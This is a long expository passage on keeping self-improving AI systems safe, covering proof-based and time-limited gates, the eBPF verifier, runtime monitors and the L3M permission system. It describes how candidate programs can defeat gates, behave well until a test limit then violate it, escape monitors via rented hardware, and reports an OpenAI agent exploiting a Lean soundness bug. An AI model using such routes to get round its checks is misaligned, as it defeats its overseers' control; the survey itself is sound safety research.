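In proof-carrying code, the kernel never has to prove that its own checker is reliable, because its designers established that before they switched it on. According to Fallenstein and Kumar, a self-replacing system can also do without such a proof if each new version comes with a proof that it is safe until the next replacement, and a simple comparison of texts shows that the replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, hasn't changed. The designers then have to establish just once that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that the conclusions of valid proofs are true. By induction, every version is safe. Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle, because nobody has to prove in T that T is reliable.

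A fixed checker therefore avoids the obstacle under these conditions:

- No version changes the checker, its axioms or the replacement mechanism.
- The proof about each version concerns that version's own behaviour, and leaves its successors to the checker.
- If a version acts on proofs that it finds while running, it submits each one to the checker before acting.
- The designers accept, on grounds outside T, that what T proves is true.

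The condition about proofs found while running is easy to overlook. Suppose a candidate program controls a dam and will open a sluice whenever it finds a proof in T that this is safe. To accept the program in advance, the checker would need a proof in T that all these openings will be safe, and the six-line derivation above applies again. If the program instead sends each proof to the checker before opening a sluice, the checker no longer needs that general proof, but it has to read every proof in full. As the system gains hardware, its proofs may get longer, and the checker has to reject any that it can't finish reading, even if the system has a short proof that the long one exists.

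A comment on *seeking collaborators*, a post about research on tiling agents, similarly argues for assuming a "fixed meta level", as long as the AI system above it can still become very powerful. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes an agent that works this way in mathematics. The agent rewrites its own tools and methods for proving theorems, but a theorem counts as proved only if a trusted copy of Lean, a widely used proof checker, confirms the proof. Lean does not check whether the agent's changes to itself are safe.

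A checker that can never change also keeps any bugs it has. According to *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, Lean's developers fixed a bug in 2026 that made Lean's core unsound, which had been found with the help of an OpenAI model. A later release fixed three more bugs, and an OpenAI agent had used one of them to prove a contradiction in two ways. Since every statement follows from a contradiction, a gate locked to the faulty version could be made to accept any program.

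People can avoid the obstacle by repairing a checker from outside. A system can also avoid it when replacing its own checker if it proves only that the old checker could have accepted every theorem the new one accepts, as the theorem prover Milawa requires. This proof compares the two checkers and doesn't involve whether their theorems are true. The obstacle returns if the new checker uses a stronger theory, which proves things the old theory can't.

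### Trust up to a limited length

Real machines can search only for proofs up to some length, and within such a limit a theory can prove a good deal about itself. *Adversarial Problems and the Limits of Uniform Resolution* (2025) collects results on how long these proofs must be. A sufficiently strong theory T can prove that no T-proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction, and the length of this proof grows only polynomially with n, for instance as n². Examining every text of n symbols would take far longer, since the number of texts grows exponentially.

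If the designers know the longest proof that a successor will be able to use, its predecessor could approve it for proofs up to that length. To do this, the predecessor needs enough computing power to write out a long proof of its own. For claims that a program never does something, the guarantee covers only a limited number of steps, because the record that would expose a late violation may exceed the length limit. If the successor gains hardware and starts to use longer proofs, somebody has to extend the guarantee.

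This works for a successor that uses the same theory, T, with more time. For a successor that also assumes T is consistent, mathematicians conjecture that T has no comparably short proofs.

A predecessor can't avoid the growing length by using one proof that covers every limit. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states a bounded form of Löb's theorem due to Andrew Critch. Suppose a theory proves that, for all k above some threshold, φ(k) is true if it has a proof of at most k symbols. Then, for every large enough k, the theory proves φ(k) in at most k symbols. So a general proof of trust would again require the theory to prove everything it was meant to trust.

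*Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2026) examines a single procedure that takes a proposed proof of any length and produces a second proof that the first does not establish a contradiction. An agent could apply the procedure to each proof it received. But the procedure does not establish the general principle that whatever is provable is true, which the agent would need in order to approve a successor before seeing its proofs.

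### Probabilities instead of proofs

Löb's theorem is about proof, and Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that it doesn't hold for reasoning with probabilities. The most developed theory of such reasoning is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. A logical inductor gives each mathematical statement a price between 0 and 1, which serves as its probability, and revises the prices each day. Imaginary traders, each a reasonably fast program, bet on the statements. The inductor must set prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

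If the prices had a simple error that lasted forever, some trader would exploit it, so the inductor has to correct such errors in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that it eventually assigns a probability near 100% to its theory having no contradictions with proofs up to any length that a program can compute from the date. They also proved a form of self-trust. Given that its own price for a statement will be above 90% at some much later date, when it has had more computing time, the inductor eventually assigns the statement a probability of about 90% or more today. This is close to what Vingean reflection requires, since the inductor doesn't have to know what the later calculation will be.

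Logical induction's guarantees hold in the limit and give no bound on how long a designer has to wait. The known algorithm is far too slow to use. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, add that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, which is a problem for a system that has to choose its first successor early. Logical induction is also a theory of belief, so somebody still has to specify how an agent should act on the probabilities.

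Demski and colleagues prove tiling theorems for agents that choose by expected utility. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, choosing the action they would have wanted to commit to before observing anything. The main theorem states that, under five assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent needs to know only that its later choices will follow the same decision rule, not what those choices will be.

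The assumptions are strong. Each modification may change the agent's response to only one observation. The agent must also judge the value of its best future choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They admit that this almost violates the Vingean principle. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this assumption and shows that an error in the agent's estimate weakens the conclusion by at most the size of the error. All these theorems give an agent reasons not to modify itself, but a system with new hardware needs reasons to accept a more capable successor.

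*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers a different kind of estimator, which would revise its estimates of mathematical quantities in response to informal arguments. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to stop such an estimator from trusting itself, but nobody yet knows how to build one. Reasoning about knowledge or belief instead of proof is not enough to avoid the problem Löb's theorem poses. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about themselves, and offers two weaker logics that remain consistent.

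Most 2026 work on self-improving AI accepts some limit. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* settles for approximate trust in a successor over a bounded period. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves limits on gates that evaluate proposed modifications, and concludes that better tests alone can't remove the difficulty that self-reference creates. Its remedy is to restrict the computation so that the gate chooses from a finite set of proposals and evaluates each within a fixed bound.

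## Can the system be confined to a class of programs that is easy to check?

A self-improving system may propose a successor that contains a copy of the gate. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Brian Moser and colleagues at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence use such a program to prove that, if candidates are unrestricted, no gate can be sound, complete and certain to halt. They show that limiting the running time and the number of candidates makes a sound and complete gate possible, at least for what the gate can measure. Designers could also restrict the candidates themselves, for instance to programs that always halt.

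### A program that contains its own gate

Moser and colleagues use a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it halts and answers 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. The gate should accept a candidate exactly when it scores higher than the current program. Suppose that the current program p answers 0, so its score is 0. The candidate q is this program:

```
def q(x):
    if gate(p, q) accepts:
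        return 0
    else:
        return 1
```

Suppose a candidate program q runs the gate on its own text, then answers 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. Only a program that answers 1 is an improvement, so the gate is unsound if it accepts q and incomplete if it rejects q. By Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can refer to its own text in this way, so every gate that always halts has a candidate like q.

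Rice's theorem implies that no such gate can exist, but this proof also constructs, for any given gate, a program q that the gate misjudges. The proof works for any score that depends only on what a program computes and takes at least two values. If safe programs score 1 and unsafe ones score 0, q is unsafe if the gate accepts it and safe if the gate rejects it. A cautious gate would reject q and lose one safe program.

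The same problem arises even if the gate only has to pick one improvement from a list of proposals whenever the list contains one, and may read the code that generates the list. The list could start with a program that answers 0 if the gate picks it and 1 if it doesn't, followed by endless copies of the current program. If the gate picks the first program, that program is no improvement, and if it doesn't, it misses the only improvement on the list.

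Making the gate random doesn't help. If a random gate always halts and errs at most a third of the time on every candidate, a computer can simulate it on every possible sequence of coin flips and take the more probable verdict. This would be a deterministic gate that is never wrong, which is impossible. Keeping the gate's code secret makes q harder to write, but q still exists, and a system that sees which of its proposals pass can learn to predict the gate. The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person.

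### Limits that can grow

To restore the guarantees, Moser and colleagues limit the number of proposals, the steps for generating each one, and the steps T for testing it. The gate generates the proposals in turn, runs each for at most T steps, and picks the first that beats the current program within that time. This procedure always finishes, never picks a proposal that fails the timed test, and finds one that passes if the limits allow.

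The program q is no longer a problem because it runs out of time and scores 0. It has to run the gate before it can answer, and the gate takes more than T steps because it simulates candidates for up to T steps each.

The limits can be constants or any other functions that the gate can compute from the current program and the proposal generator before it starts testing. For a system that adds hardware, this is the most useful part of the result, because the designers can fix a rule without knowing how large the machine will become. For example, T could be the number of steps that the current machine performs in a minute, if the gate receives a correct figure for the machine's speed. At 10^9 steps per second, T is 6 × 10^10, and testing 1,000 proposals one after another takes about 17 hours. On a machine a thousand times faster, T is 6 × 10^13 and the tests still take about 17 hours.

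The rule does not help if the total number of steps the system will ever perform isn't available when the gate tests a candidate. Suppose a candidate rents more machines after the gate accepts it, and then runs for far more than T steps. The test doesn't cover what it does after step T. The operators could require a new test before any extra machines are switched on, or set T high enough to include a planned purchase. But if nobody has limited the system's future hardware, the gate cannot compute the total.

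A computable limit can also be far too large to use. Moser and colleagues extend their result to agents that interact with an environment, provided that the numbers of actions, observations and rounds are finite and the gate can compute exact probabilities and rewards. With ten possible observations per round, 20 rounds produce up to 10^20 different histories. A machine a thousand times faster could examine only three more rounds in the same time.

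### Why a proof-based gate misses infinitely many improvements

A gate can avoid time limits on candidates by requiring a proof that each one improves on the current program. A computer could list every pair of current program and candidate that such a gate would ever accept. It would go through all possible texts and, whenever a text is a valid proof of improvement, print the pair that the proof is about.

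But no computer can list all the pairs in which the candidate really is an improvement. A candidate that answers 1 improves on every program that scores 0, including those that run forever. For any program M, we can write a program that runs M and then answers 1, and this program scores 0 exactly when M never halts. A full list of improvements would therefore give us a list of all the programs that never halt, which no computer can produce.

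So a sound gate must miss some improvements. It must in fact miss infinitely many, because if it missed only finitely many, somebody could complete the computer's list by adding the missing pairs.

With this score, however, the only hard part is proving that the current program fails. If there is a record of the current program answering 0, a record of the candidate answering 1 completes the proof, and the gate can accept every candidate that improves on that program.

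Safety is harder, because "this program never answers 7" is a claim about every input, and a record of a single run can't establish it. No computer can list all the programs that satisfy this requirement, so by the same argument a sound proof-based gate rejects infinitely many safe candidates, whatever the current program is. The theorem doesn't show whether any of those candidates would have been useful.

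### Five accepted updates that make a system worse

A gate with a time limit is sound and complete only for the score it measures. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the measured score rises with every update while the true score falls. Suppose there are ten tasks, numbered 0 to 9. The true score is the number of tasks a program eventually solves, and the measured score is the number it solves within T steps.

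The original program solves all ten tasks, but it waits T + 1 steps before each answer, so its measured score is 0. After each update, the program solves one more task immediately and gives a wrong answer on one more task at the other end of the list.

| Updates accepted | Solved in time | Solved too late | Never solved | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
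| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate correctly accepts every update, because each one raises the measured score. None of these programs refers to the gate or is designed to deceive it. The same could happen with a safety test, since a program might behave well for T steps and then do something forbidden at step T + 1.

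Faster hardware could reveal the loss. If the operators raised the time limit a thousandfold and retested the stored versions, the original program would score 10 and the latest one 5. But new candidates could be slow enough to exceed the new limit too. Moser and colleagues recommend a fixed limit for routine tests and an occasional retest with a longer one. It is an open question how fast the true score can fall when a system adapts to the retest schedule.

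### Languages in which every program halts

Designers can avoid the halting problem by choosing a language in which every program halts. In the simplest such languages, the only kind of loop is "repeat n times", where the program fixes n before the loop starts and can't change it. One can prove by induction on a program's structure that it always finishes. The proof assistants Coq and Lean have more flexible rules, which by default require an argument that each recursive function terminates.

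Such a language excludes open-ended searches. A program can look for an even number below n that is not the sum of two primes, but it can't simply continue until it finds one. In practice this excludes few useful calculations, because a programmer can nearly always set a limit far beyond what any machine could reach. For the same reason, the guarantee is weak. This program halts, but only after more than 10^301 rounds of waiting:

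```
x = 1
repeat 1000 times:
    x = x + x
repeat x times:
    wait
```

The language also excludes an interpreter for all its own programs, which a self-improving system might use. Suppose `run(p, x)` were such an interpreter, written in the language. Then the language would also contain a program d that takes any text x and returns `run(x, x) + 1`. Given its own text, d would have to return one more than it returns, so no such interpreter can exist. The language does allow an interpreter that stops after a given number of steps, so the system can still test its successors under a time limit.

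Confining the system to programs that are easy to check can make those programs much longer. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that, for any computable function f, some calculation has an ordinary program of some length s but no program of length f(s) or less in the simple loop language.

More hardware doesn't affect the guarantee of halting, since a program that halts on a small machine also halts on a large one if it runs the same way. But halting alone does not make safety easy to check. A program in this language can still run any program M for a given number of steps and answer 7 if M has halted by then. As before, it follows that no algorithm can decide whether any given program in the language is safe.

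### Networks built from verified parts

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI systems from a finite set of verified models and operations. Designers would prove that each part has the required property and that each way of combining parts preserves it. Every finite combination would then have the property, which gives an infinite class of verified systems.

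Halting is easy to preserve when parts are combined. An ordinary neural network is a finite stack of layers made of additions, multiplications and simple functions. Each of these takes a fixed amount of computation, so the network always halts. Other properties are harder to preserve. Suppose the output must differ from the input by at most 1. A part that adds 1 meets this requirement, but two of these parts in a row add 2 and violate it.

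Melo and colleagues assume there is a judge, a program that approves or rejects any output for a given input. If the network's input has L bits, a computer can check whether the network always satisfies the judge by trying all 2^L inputs. At a billion inputs per second, checking every 46-bit input would take a little under a day. A machine a thousand times faster could handle 56 bits in the same time, but even a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits. Gumbau Mezquita objects that such finite checks do not settle a claim about all finite hardware.

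Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge while the system operates and replacing any output it rejects with a default that it approves. This guarantees approved outputs from any model that halts, without analysing the model. The system becomes slower and sometimes less useful, and the guarantee is only as good as the judge. They acknowledge that writing the judge is the main difficulty.

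Putting the model in a loop can break the guarantee. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time until it produces an end marker. Nothing ensures that it will produce one, so existing systems also stop it after a fixed number of tokens. An agent calls the model repeatedly, and this outer loop may never end. Even if every output passes the judge, the sequence may not be safe, since a judge that approves any payment below $1,000 could approve a thousand of them.

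For agents, Melo and colleagues propose a counter or a built-in mechanism that eventually forces the whole system into a final state. They suggest a limit of around 2^80 steps and about 32 final states, few enough for specialists to examine each one. Running 2^80 steps would take about 38 years at 10^15 steps per second, but only two weeks on a machine a thousand times faster. They also suggest a penalty that grows with running time until it outweighs any reward. The penalty would stop a system only if the system acted to maximise reward minus penalty, whereas a counter outside the system's control would work regardless of the system's goals.

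The class excludes programs meant to run indefinitely, such as the controller of a power station. The controller could stop and restart at intervals, but the designers would then need to verify what each run passes on to the next. A network stays in the class after a thousandfold increase in hardware, because a network with a thousand times as many layers is still a finite combination of the same parts. Melo and colleagues note that a halting guarantee makes alignment decidable in principle but doesn't ensure that a system is aligned.

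### Changes that preserve a property

Designers can also restrict the changes a system makes, rather than its programs. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, first published in 2000, Gordon (2011) studies agents that follow plans with a finite number of states. In each state, the plan specifies which actions the agent may take and which state comes next. The agents verify their plans before they start work and keep adjusting them afterward.

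In Gordon's example, two rovers collect samples on a planet and pass them to a lander. One requirement is that a rover never delivers samples while the lander is transmitting to Earth. Suppose the transmitter breaks and the lander deletes "transmit" from its plan. The old plan already allowed every sequence of actions that the new one allows. So if all the old sequences met the requirement, all the new ones do too, and nobody has to check the plan again. The same argument works for any requirement on sequences of actions. But an agent that deletes too much may be left with a useless plan that allows nothing, and that plan would still satisfy every such requirement.

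An agent can also redirect a transition, for example by staying in its current state instead of moving to the next one. If there is a single plan, this makes no new action possible, so requirements that something never happens still hold. Requirements that something eventually happens may fail, because the agent could now stay in the same state forever. If several agents each have their own plan, deletions remain safe, but redirecting a transition can break even a "never" requirement, because it can create a new combination of their states.

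After adding a new transition or action, the agent has no guarantee that its plan still passes, so it has to check the plan again. Gordon developed quick checks for one kind of addition, in which the plan lets an extra action trigger an existing transition. These checks cover only the affected transition instead of the whole plan. She timed them on random plans for three agents with 25 or 45 states each, which combine into joint plans of 15,625 or 91,125 states. She averaged the times over 30 runs on a workstation of the period.

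| Requirement | States per agent | Full check (seconds) | Quick check (seconds) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something never happens | 25 | 0.0235 | 0.000001 | 24,000 |
| Something never happens | 45 | 0.205 | 0.000002 | 100,000 |
| One event always follows another | 25 | 96.6 | 0.000007 | 14 million |
| One event always follows another | 45 | 2,871 | 0.000006 | 480 million |

The quick check for "never" requirements is sound and complete. The quick check for requirements that one event follow another is sound but incomplete. A third of its verdicts on the smaller plans and half of its verdicts on the larger plans were false alarms. Gordon considers this acceptable because an agent can try many other changes in the time one full check takes.

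The largest speed-ups require changes this narrow. When an agent changed an arbitrary transition in its own plan, a more general method rechecked the larger plans for the second type of requirement in 0.09 seconds, compared with 0.77 seconds for a full check.

The results about safe changes hold for plans of any size, so they still apply after a thousandfold increase in hardware. Full checks gain less from the extra hardware. Adding a fourth agent with 45 states multiplies the number of joint states by 45, and adding a fifth as well brings the total increase to a factor of 2,025, so a machine a thousand times faster could check four agents but not five.

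Gordon's methods don't cover requirements with deadlines, plans that involve chance, or agents whose behaviour comes from a large neural network instead of an explicit plan. The changes that never need checking only remove or redirect behaviour, so a system that uses its extra hardware to do something new has to make additions, which have no guarantee.

### The Linux eBPF verifier

The most widely used gate of this kind is in the Linux kernel, which since 2014 has accepted small programs in a restricted language called eBPF. People use these programs to filter network traffic and monitor computers. A component called the verifier analyses each program and tries to establish that it is safe, whereas Necula and Lee's kernel required each program to come with a proof.

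*The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024) describes how the eBPF verifier works. The verifier steps through a program without running it and tracks what each register might contain. Suppose a program reads a number between 0 and 255 from a packet and uses it as a position in a table of 100 bytes. The verifier rejects this because the position might be 255. If the program first tests whether the number is below 100, the verifier considers each outcome separately. On the path where the test succeeds, it narrows the range to 0–99 and allows the access.

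The verifier also checks that programs release the memory and locks they take and never hold two locks at once. To ensure that programs halt, it limits the total number of instructions it examines over all paths, and rejects the program if it reaches the limit before finishing. To save work, it stops examining a path when it reaches a situation equivalent to one it has already found safe.

Until 2019, Linux limited all eBPF programs to 4,096 instructions. It then raised the limit to one million for privileged users, such as administrators, and kept it at 4,096 for everyone else. *SafeBPF* (2024) lists these as the current limits and notes that the verifier can reject correctly compiled programs because some of its rules conflict with the compiler's optimisations.

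Some useful programs have been hard to fit within these limits. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examines 72 workarounds in popular eBPF projects. Of these, 27 broke up a large program that exceeded the verifier's limits, and nine dealt with bugs in the verifier. The developers of another project, BMC, had to split their code into seven programs. The limit has risen since then, but *Rex* argues that the underlying mismatch between the programming language and the verifier remains.

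A simple loop can still exceed the higher limit. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) describes a loop for which the verifier examines 3K + 13 instructions if it runs for K rounds. With 350,000 rounds, the total is 1,050,013, so the verifier rejects the program, even though the loop is on a path that can never run. The verifier keeps several descriptions of each register's possible values, and on this path no value fits all of them, but the verifier doesn't detect the contradiction. With the paper's proposed fix, it detects the dead path after ten instructions, however many rounds the loop has.

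In other cases, the verifier loses a fact it needs, such as the range of a number, well before the instruction at which it rejects the program. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) presents a tool that finds where this happens. With the tool, a language model repaired 38 of 75 rejected programs at the first attempt, compared with 22 without it. A self-improving system could similarly rewrite its rejected candidates until they pass, and so lose fewer safe programs to an incomplete gate.

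The verifier also accepts faulty programs. *Heimdall* (2026) describes nine classes of bug that pass the verifier in version 6.8 of the kernel. For example, a program may call a kernel function to fill a piece of memory and then use the contents without checking whether the call succeeded. The verifier confirms that the program may access the memory, but not that the data are meaningful. *Heimdall* found nine such bugs in real programs, and developers have fixed eight of them. These bugs pass because the specification does not rule them out. Mistakes in the verifier itself are more dangerous, because it may then accept programs that violate the specification. At a hacking contest in 2020, Manfred Paul exploited an error in how the verifier tracked 32-bit values to take full control of a Linux computer.

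The rules of the class would still apply on hardware a thousand times faster, but larger programs would benefit only if somebody raised the instruction limit. With a limit of a billion instructions, even the unmodified verifier could accept the loop above with up to about 333 million rounds. Programs with many branches would gain much less. Twenty yes-or-no tests in a row can produce 2^20, or about a million, paths if the verifier can't treat any of them as equivalent, so a limit a thousand times higher leaves room for only about ten more tests.

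Linux can limit eBPF programs to such a restrictive class because an eBPF program is usually a small part of a larger application, and the rest of the application runs outside the kernel without passing the verifier. A self-improving system could be divided similarly, with only the parts that can do serious damage written in the restricted language. The rest could be any program that the new hardware can run, as long as it can act only through the verified parts.

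## Can the limits be placed on what programs may do, whatever the program?

Designers can check each action when a program requests it, without fixing in advance which programs the system may run. A component called a monitor receives every request and can block the action before it happens. The memory pool from the first section works this way, and the proof about it holds for any program that sends requests.

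A monitor blocks a forbidden action when a program requests it. It doesn't have to predict what the program will do, so Rice's theorem is no obstacle. It can therefore let a program run that a proof-based gate might never accept, such as one that would request a forbidden action only if it found a contradiction in set theory.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and stops the program just before a violation. Such a monitor knows only what the program has done so far and what it is about to do. Any policy it enforces must therefore meet three conditions:

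- Whether a run of the program is acceptable depends on that run alone, not on other runs the program might have had.
- If the start of a run is unacceptable, no later step can make the run acceptable.
- Every unacceptable run is already unacceptable after some finite number of steps.

Policies that meet all three are called safety properties. Roughly, they require that some bad thing never happens. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs to remember only one fact:

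```
has_read = false
for each action a the program requests:
    if a is a send and has_read:
        stop the program
    if a is a file read:
        has_read = true
    carry out a
```

By induction on the number of actions, no program running under this monitor ever sends a message after reading a file.

A monitor can't enforce an information-flow policy, which is a limit on what an observer can learn. Suppose a program reads a secret bit, which is 0, and then sends the message 0. The message reveals the secret if the program would have sent 1 for a secret of 1, but reveals nothing if it would have sent 0 either way. The monitor sees the same actions in both cases, because they differ only in a run that didn't happen. It can enforce a stricter policy, such as the ban on sending after reading, but this also blocks harmless messages. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) finds the same gap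 in recent defences for AI agents, because these defences check only one run at a time.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the theory to agents that send email and transfer money. A monitor can enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient because it can keep a running total, unlike a judge that looks at each payment separately. But a ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients depends on what a message means, which only a fallible classifier can decide. For such policies, Ray shows that designers must trade off missed violations against blocked harmless actions.

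The policy itself may also contain mistakes. *Tether* (2026) uses a policy of 24 rules for agents and proves in Lean that seven safety invariants hold after every finite sequence of actions the rules allow. A language model helps write the proofs, and Lean checks them. The theorem is about the rules, so it doesn't depend on which program the agent runs.

For Schneider's result to hold, the monitor must also see every relevant action and be able to stop the program, and the program must be unable to change the monitor.

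### Programs that state their own permissions

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon that applies such limits to AI agents that extend themselves. L3M is a runtime, the software that turns a language model's requests into actions. It is written in Lean, so its developers can prove theorems about the code that actually runs. They assume that the model may request anything, so the theorems would apply equally to a far more capable model.

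A person gives the first agent a grant, a record of what it may do, such as which directories it may change and which websites it may contact. L3M creates a token for each permission in the grant. Every function that touches files, the network or other agents requires the matching token, so a program without the token can't express the request.

An agent can add tools to L3M by writing Lean programs. A program's type, which Lean checks before the program runs, lists the kinds of access the program needs. For example, if an agent writes a program to count the unfinished items in its source files, the type lists only reading files. If the program also contacted a website without listing network access, Lean would reject it. If it did list network access but the agent had no network token, L3M wouldn't offer the program as a tool, so the agent can't gain new permissions by adding tools. Like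 the proof in proof-carrying code, the type allows a program to be checked before it runs, but it limits only what the program can reach and doesn't guarantee that its answers are correct.

An agent can also create child agents. L3M refuses a request to give a child a wider grant than its parent's. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, had already built a system on the same principle, that an agent may gain tools but not authority. According to Eisenach and colleagues, that system relies on run-time checks and test reports, whereas L3M's rules for admitting programs are theorems.

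The main theorems are narrower than a general claim that L3M is safe:

| What the theorem guarantees | What it rests on or leaves out |
|---|---|
| A file tool cannot name a path outside the agent's directories | Covers the text of the path; run-time checks handle links between files |
| A child's grant never exceeds its parent's at creation, and no agent can issue a grant to itself | Covers records that agents can write, not grants that a person changes later |
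| L3M creates a token only for a permission in the grant | Checks during the build, not a proof, prevent forged tokens |
| The budgets of a parent and its children stay within the parent's original budget | Covers one round of lending |
| An admitted program uses only approved building blocks | Covers those the program names directly; assumes that Lean's processing of the source is right |
| Under the default settings, a tool always goes to review if its effects can't be undone and no token limits them | Says nothing about whether the review reaches the right verdict |
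| L3M can restore an edited file to its earlier contents | Assumes that Git, which stores the old version, returns the same data |

All seven also depend on Lean's kernel, which had the soundness bugs described earlier. The rest of the trusted base includes the Lean compiler, six small files of C code, the Linux kernel, Git and a few other programs, the model provider's interface, and the person who writes the first grant. Eisenach and colleagues argue that the separate checks together make the whole system safe, but they haven't proved it. An agent can still do damage within its grant.

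### What the limits cost

Eisenach and colleagues measured how much work agents can do under these limits. They gave Claude Opus 5 three attempts at each of 37 tasks chosen from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. In the most restricted versions, the agent had no shell, so it could not run arbitrary commands, and it could use only tools whose effects were limited by a token or could be undone by L3M.

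| Setup | Tasks solved within three attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, with permission checks off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a shell and no review | 41.7% |
| L3M without a shell | 27.0% |
| L3M without a shell or self-written programs | 24.3% |

L3M solved about a third fewer tasks without the shell. Eisenach and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between L3M with a shell and Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, to L3M being a first version that they hadn't tuned. Self-written programs added less than three percentage points, or about one task, so the trial provides little evidence of how useful self-extension is.

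In another test, a second model reviewed each shell command, and a person would have decided only when the two models still disagreed. They still disagreed on 2.4% of the reviewed commands. Review roughly doubled the number of model calls and had no significant effect on success. None of these figures measures safety. Eisenach and colleagues also mention improving agents as a possible use of L3M, but report no measured gains from it.

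### How a budget could limit computing power

A parent program can copy its permissions to its children, but it has to divide its compute budget among them. If the parent may read a directory, ten children may read it too without exceeding the parent's permission. But if a parent with a budget of 100 units gave each of ten children 100 units, together they could use 1,000. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a ceiling on compute cost that can only fall from parent to child, but somebody also has to track the total across all the children.

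Under L3M's budget theorem, when a parent lends to its children, the children's limits plus whatever the parent has left never exceed the parent's original limit. The theorem covers one round of lending, and Eisenach and colleagues note that covering a whole run would need a further invariant for later loans and returns.

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) gives a proof for a whole family of agents. Its rule is that every agent's own spending plus its children's budgets must be at most its own budget:

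own spending + sum of children's budgets ≤ own budget.

An agent without children stays within its budget, and it has no descendants to add to its spending. Now take an agent with children, and suppose that each child and its descendants together stay within the child's budget. Then the agent and its descendants together spend at most the left-hand side of the rule, which is at most the agent's budget. By induction up the family tree, the whole family stays within the first agent's budget, however many agents it contains and whatever programs they run.

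If the units were processor steps, this would limit computing power directly. A family with a budget of 10^15 steps could run for about 12 days on one machine that performs 10^9 steps per second, or for about 17 minutes on a thousand such machines. The extra machines would let it finish sooner but not compute more. A budget in hours per agent would not limit computing power in this way, because a faster machine does more in an hour.

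L3M instead limits how many times the agents can call a model, but one call to a large model may use far more computing power than a call to a small one. Programs the agents write can also loop over thousands of files without calling a model. To limit total computing power, L3M would have to meter that work too.

Metering can also come too late. *Agent Contracts* (2026) has a similar rule for dividing budgets, but Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, point out that its monitor checks only between actions, so a single call can exceed the budget before the monitor detects it. They also describe how agents can overspend even when the budget is divided correctly. Suppose two agents may each make one payment. The first agent pays. The second sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost, so the system assumes the payment failed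 and returns the unit, which the first agent then spends. If the second agent's request later goes through, the agents have made three payments on a budget of two. Zhu and Wang propose treating a unit as spent until reliable evidence shows that the action didn't happen and no longer can. Some units may stay locked forever, but the total never exceeds the budget.

### Outside purchases and new machines

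The guarantee covers only actions that the monitor controls. Zhu and Wang assume that agents can act only through a gateway that checks every payment, and their theorem doesn't cover anything done another way. L3M's budget likewise covers only its own agents. If an agent uses a cloud account, Amazon's cloud service, not L3M, controls what the account may do. Eisenach and colleagues have designed but not built a way for agents to start other agents on a different host.

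*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. For example, a monitor can block logins for three minutes after a failure, because it controls logins, but it can't guarantee that every request gets an answer within three minutes, because it can't stop time from passing.

The same distinction applies to rented hardware. Suppose a policy limits all machines together to 10^15 steps, and the monitor can't stop a rented machine once it is running. Then the monitor can't enforce the policy exactly, because the rented machine may take the step that exceeds the limit. If every rental has to go through the monitor, it can enforce a stricter policy that forbids rentals or counts in advance every step a machine could take before its lease ends. A spending cap is weaker, because the same sum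 buys more computing power as prices fall.

People can also raise the limits. L3M's theorems allow for this by excluding changes that a person makes to a grant. If the operators buy a thousand new machines and increase the budget to match, every theorem still holds, but the limit is a thousand times higher.

### A fixed checker and a changing agent

A system with fixed limits on its actions still needs a way to judge whether its changes are improvements. Two experiments from July 2026 tested who should control that judgement.

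*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* describes agents that could rewrite their prompts, tools and methods for proving theorems, but not the code that checked and scored their proofs. The first agent made a single attempt at each problem. In each of 15 generations, the system built up to three new agents from earlier ones and tested each on 76 tasks. It replaced tasks that all the agents had solved, sometimes with harder ones. In a second run, the tasks stayed the same.

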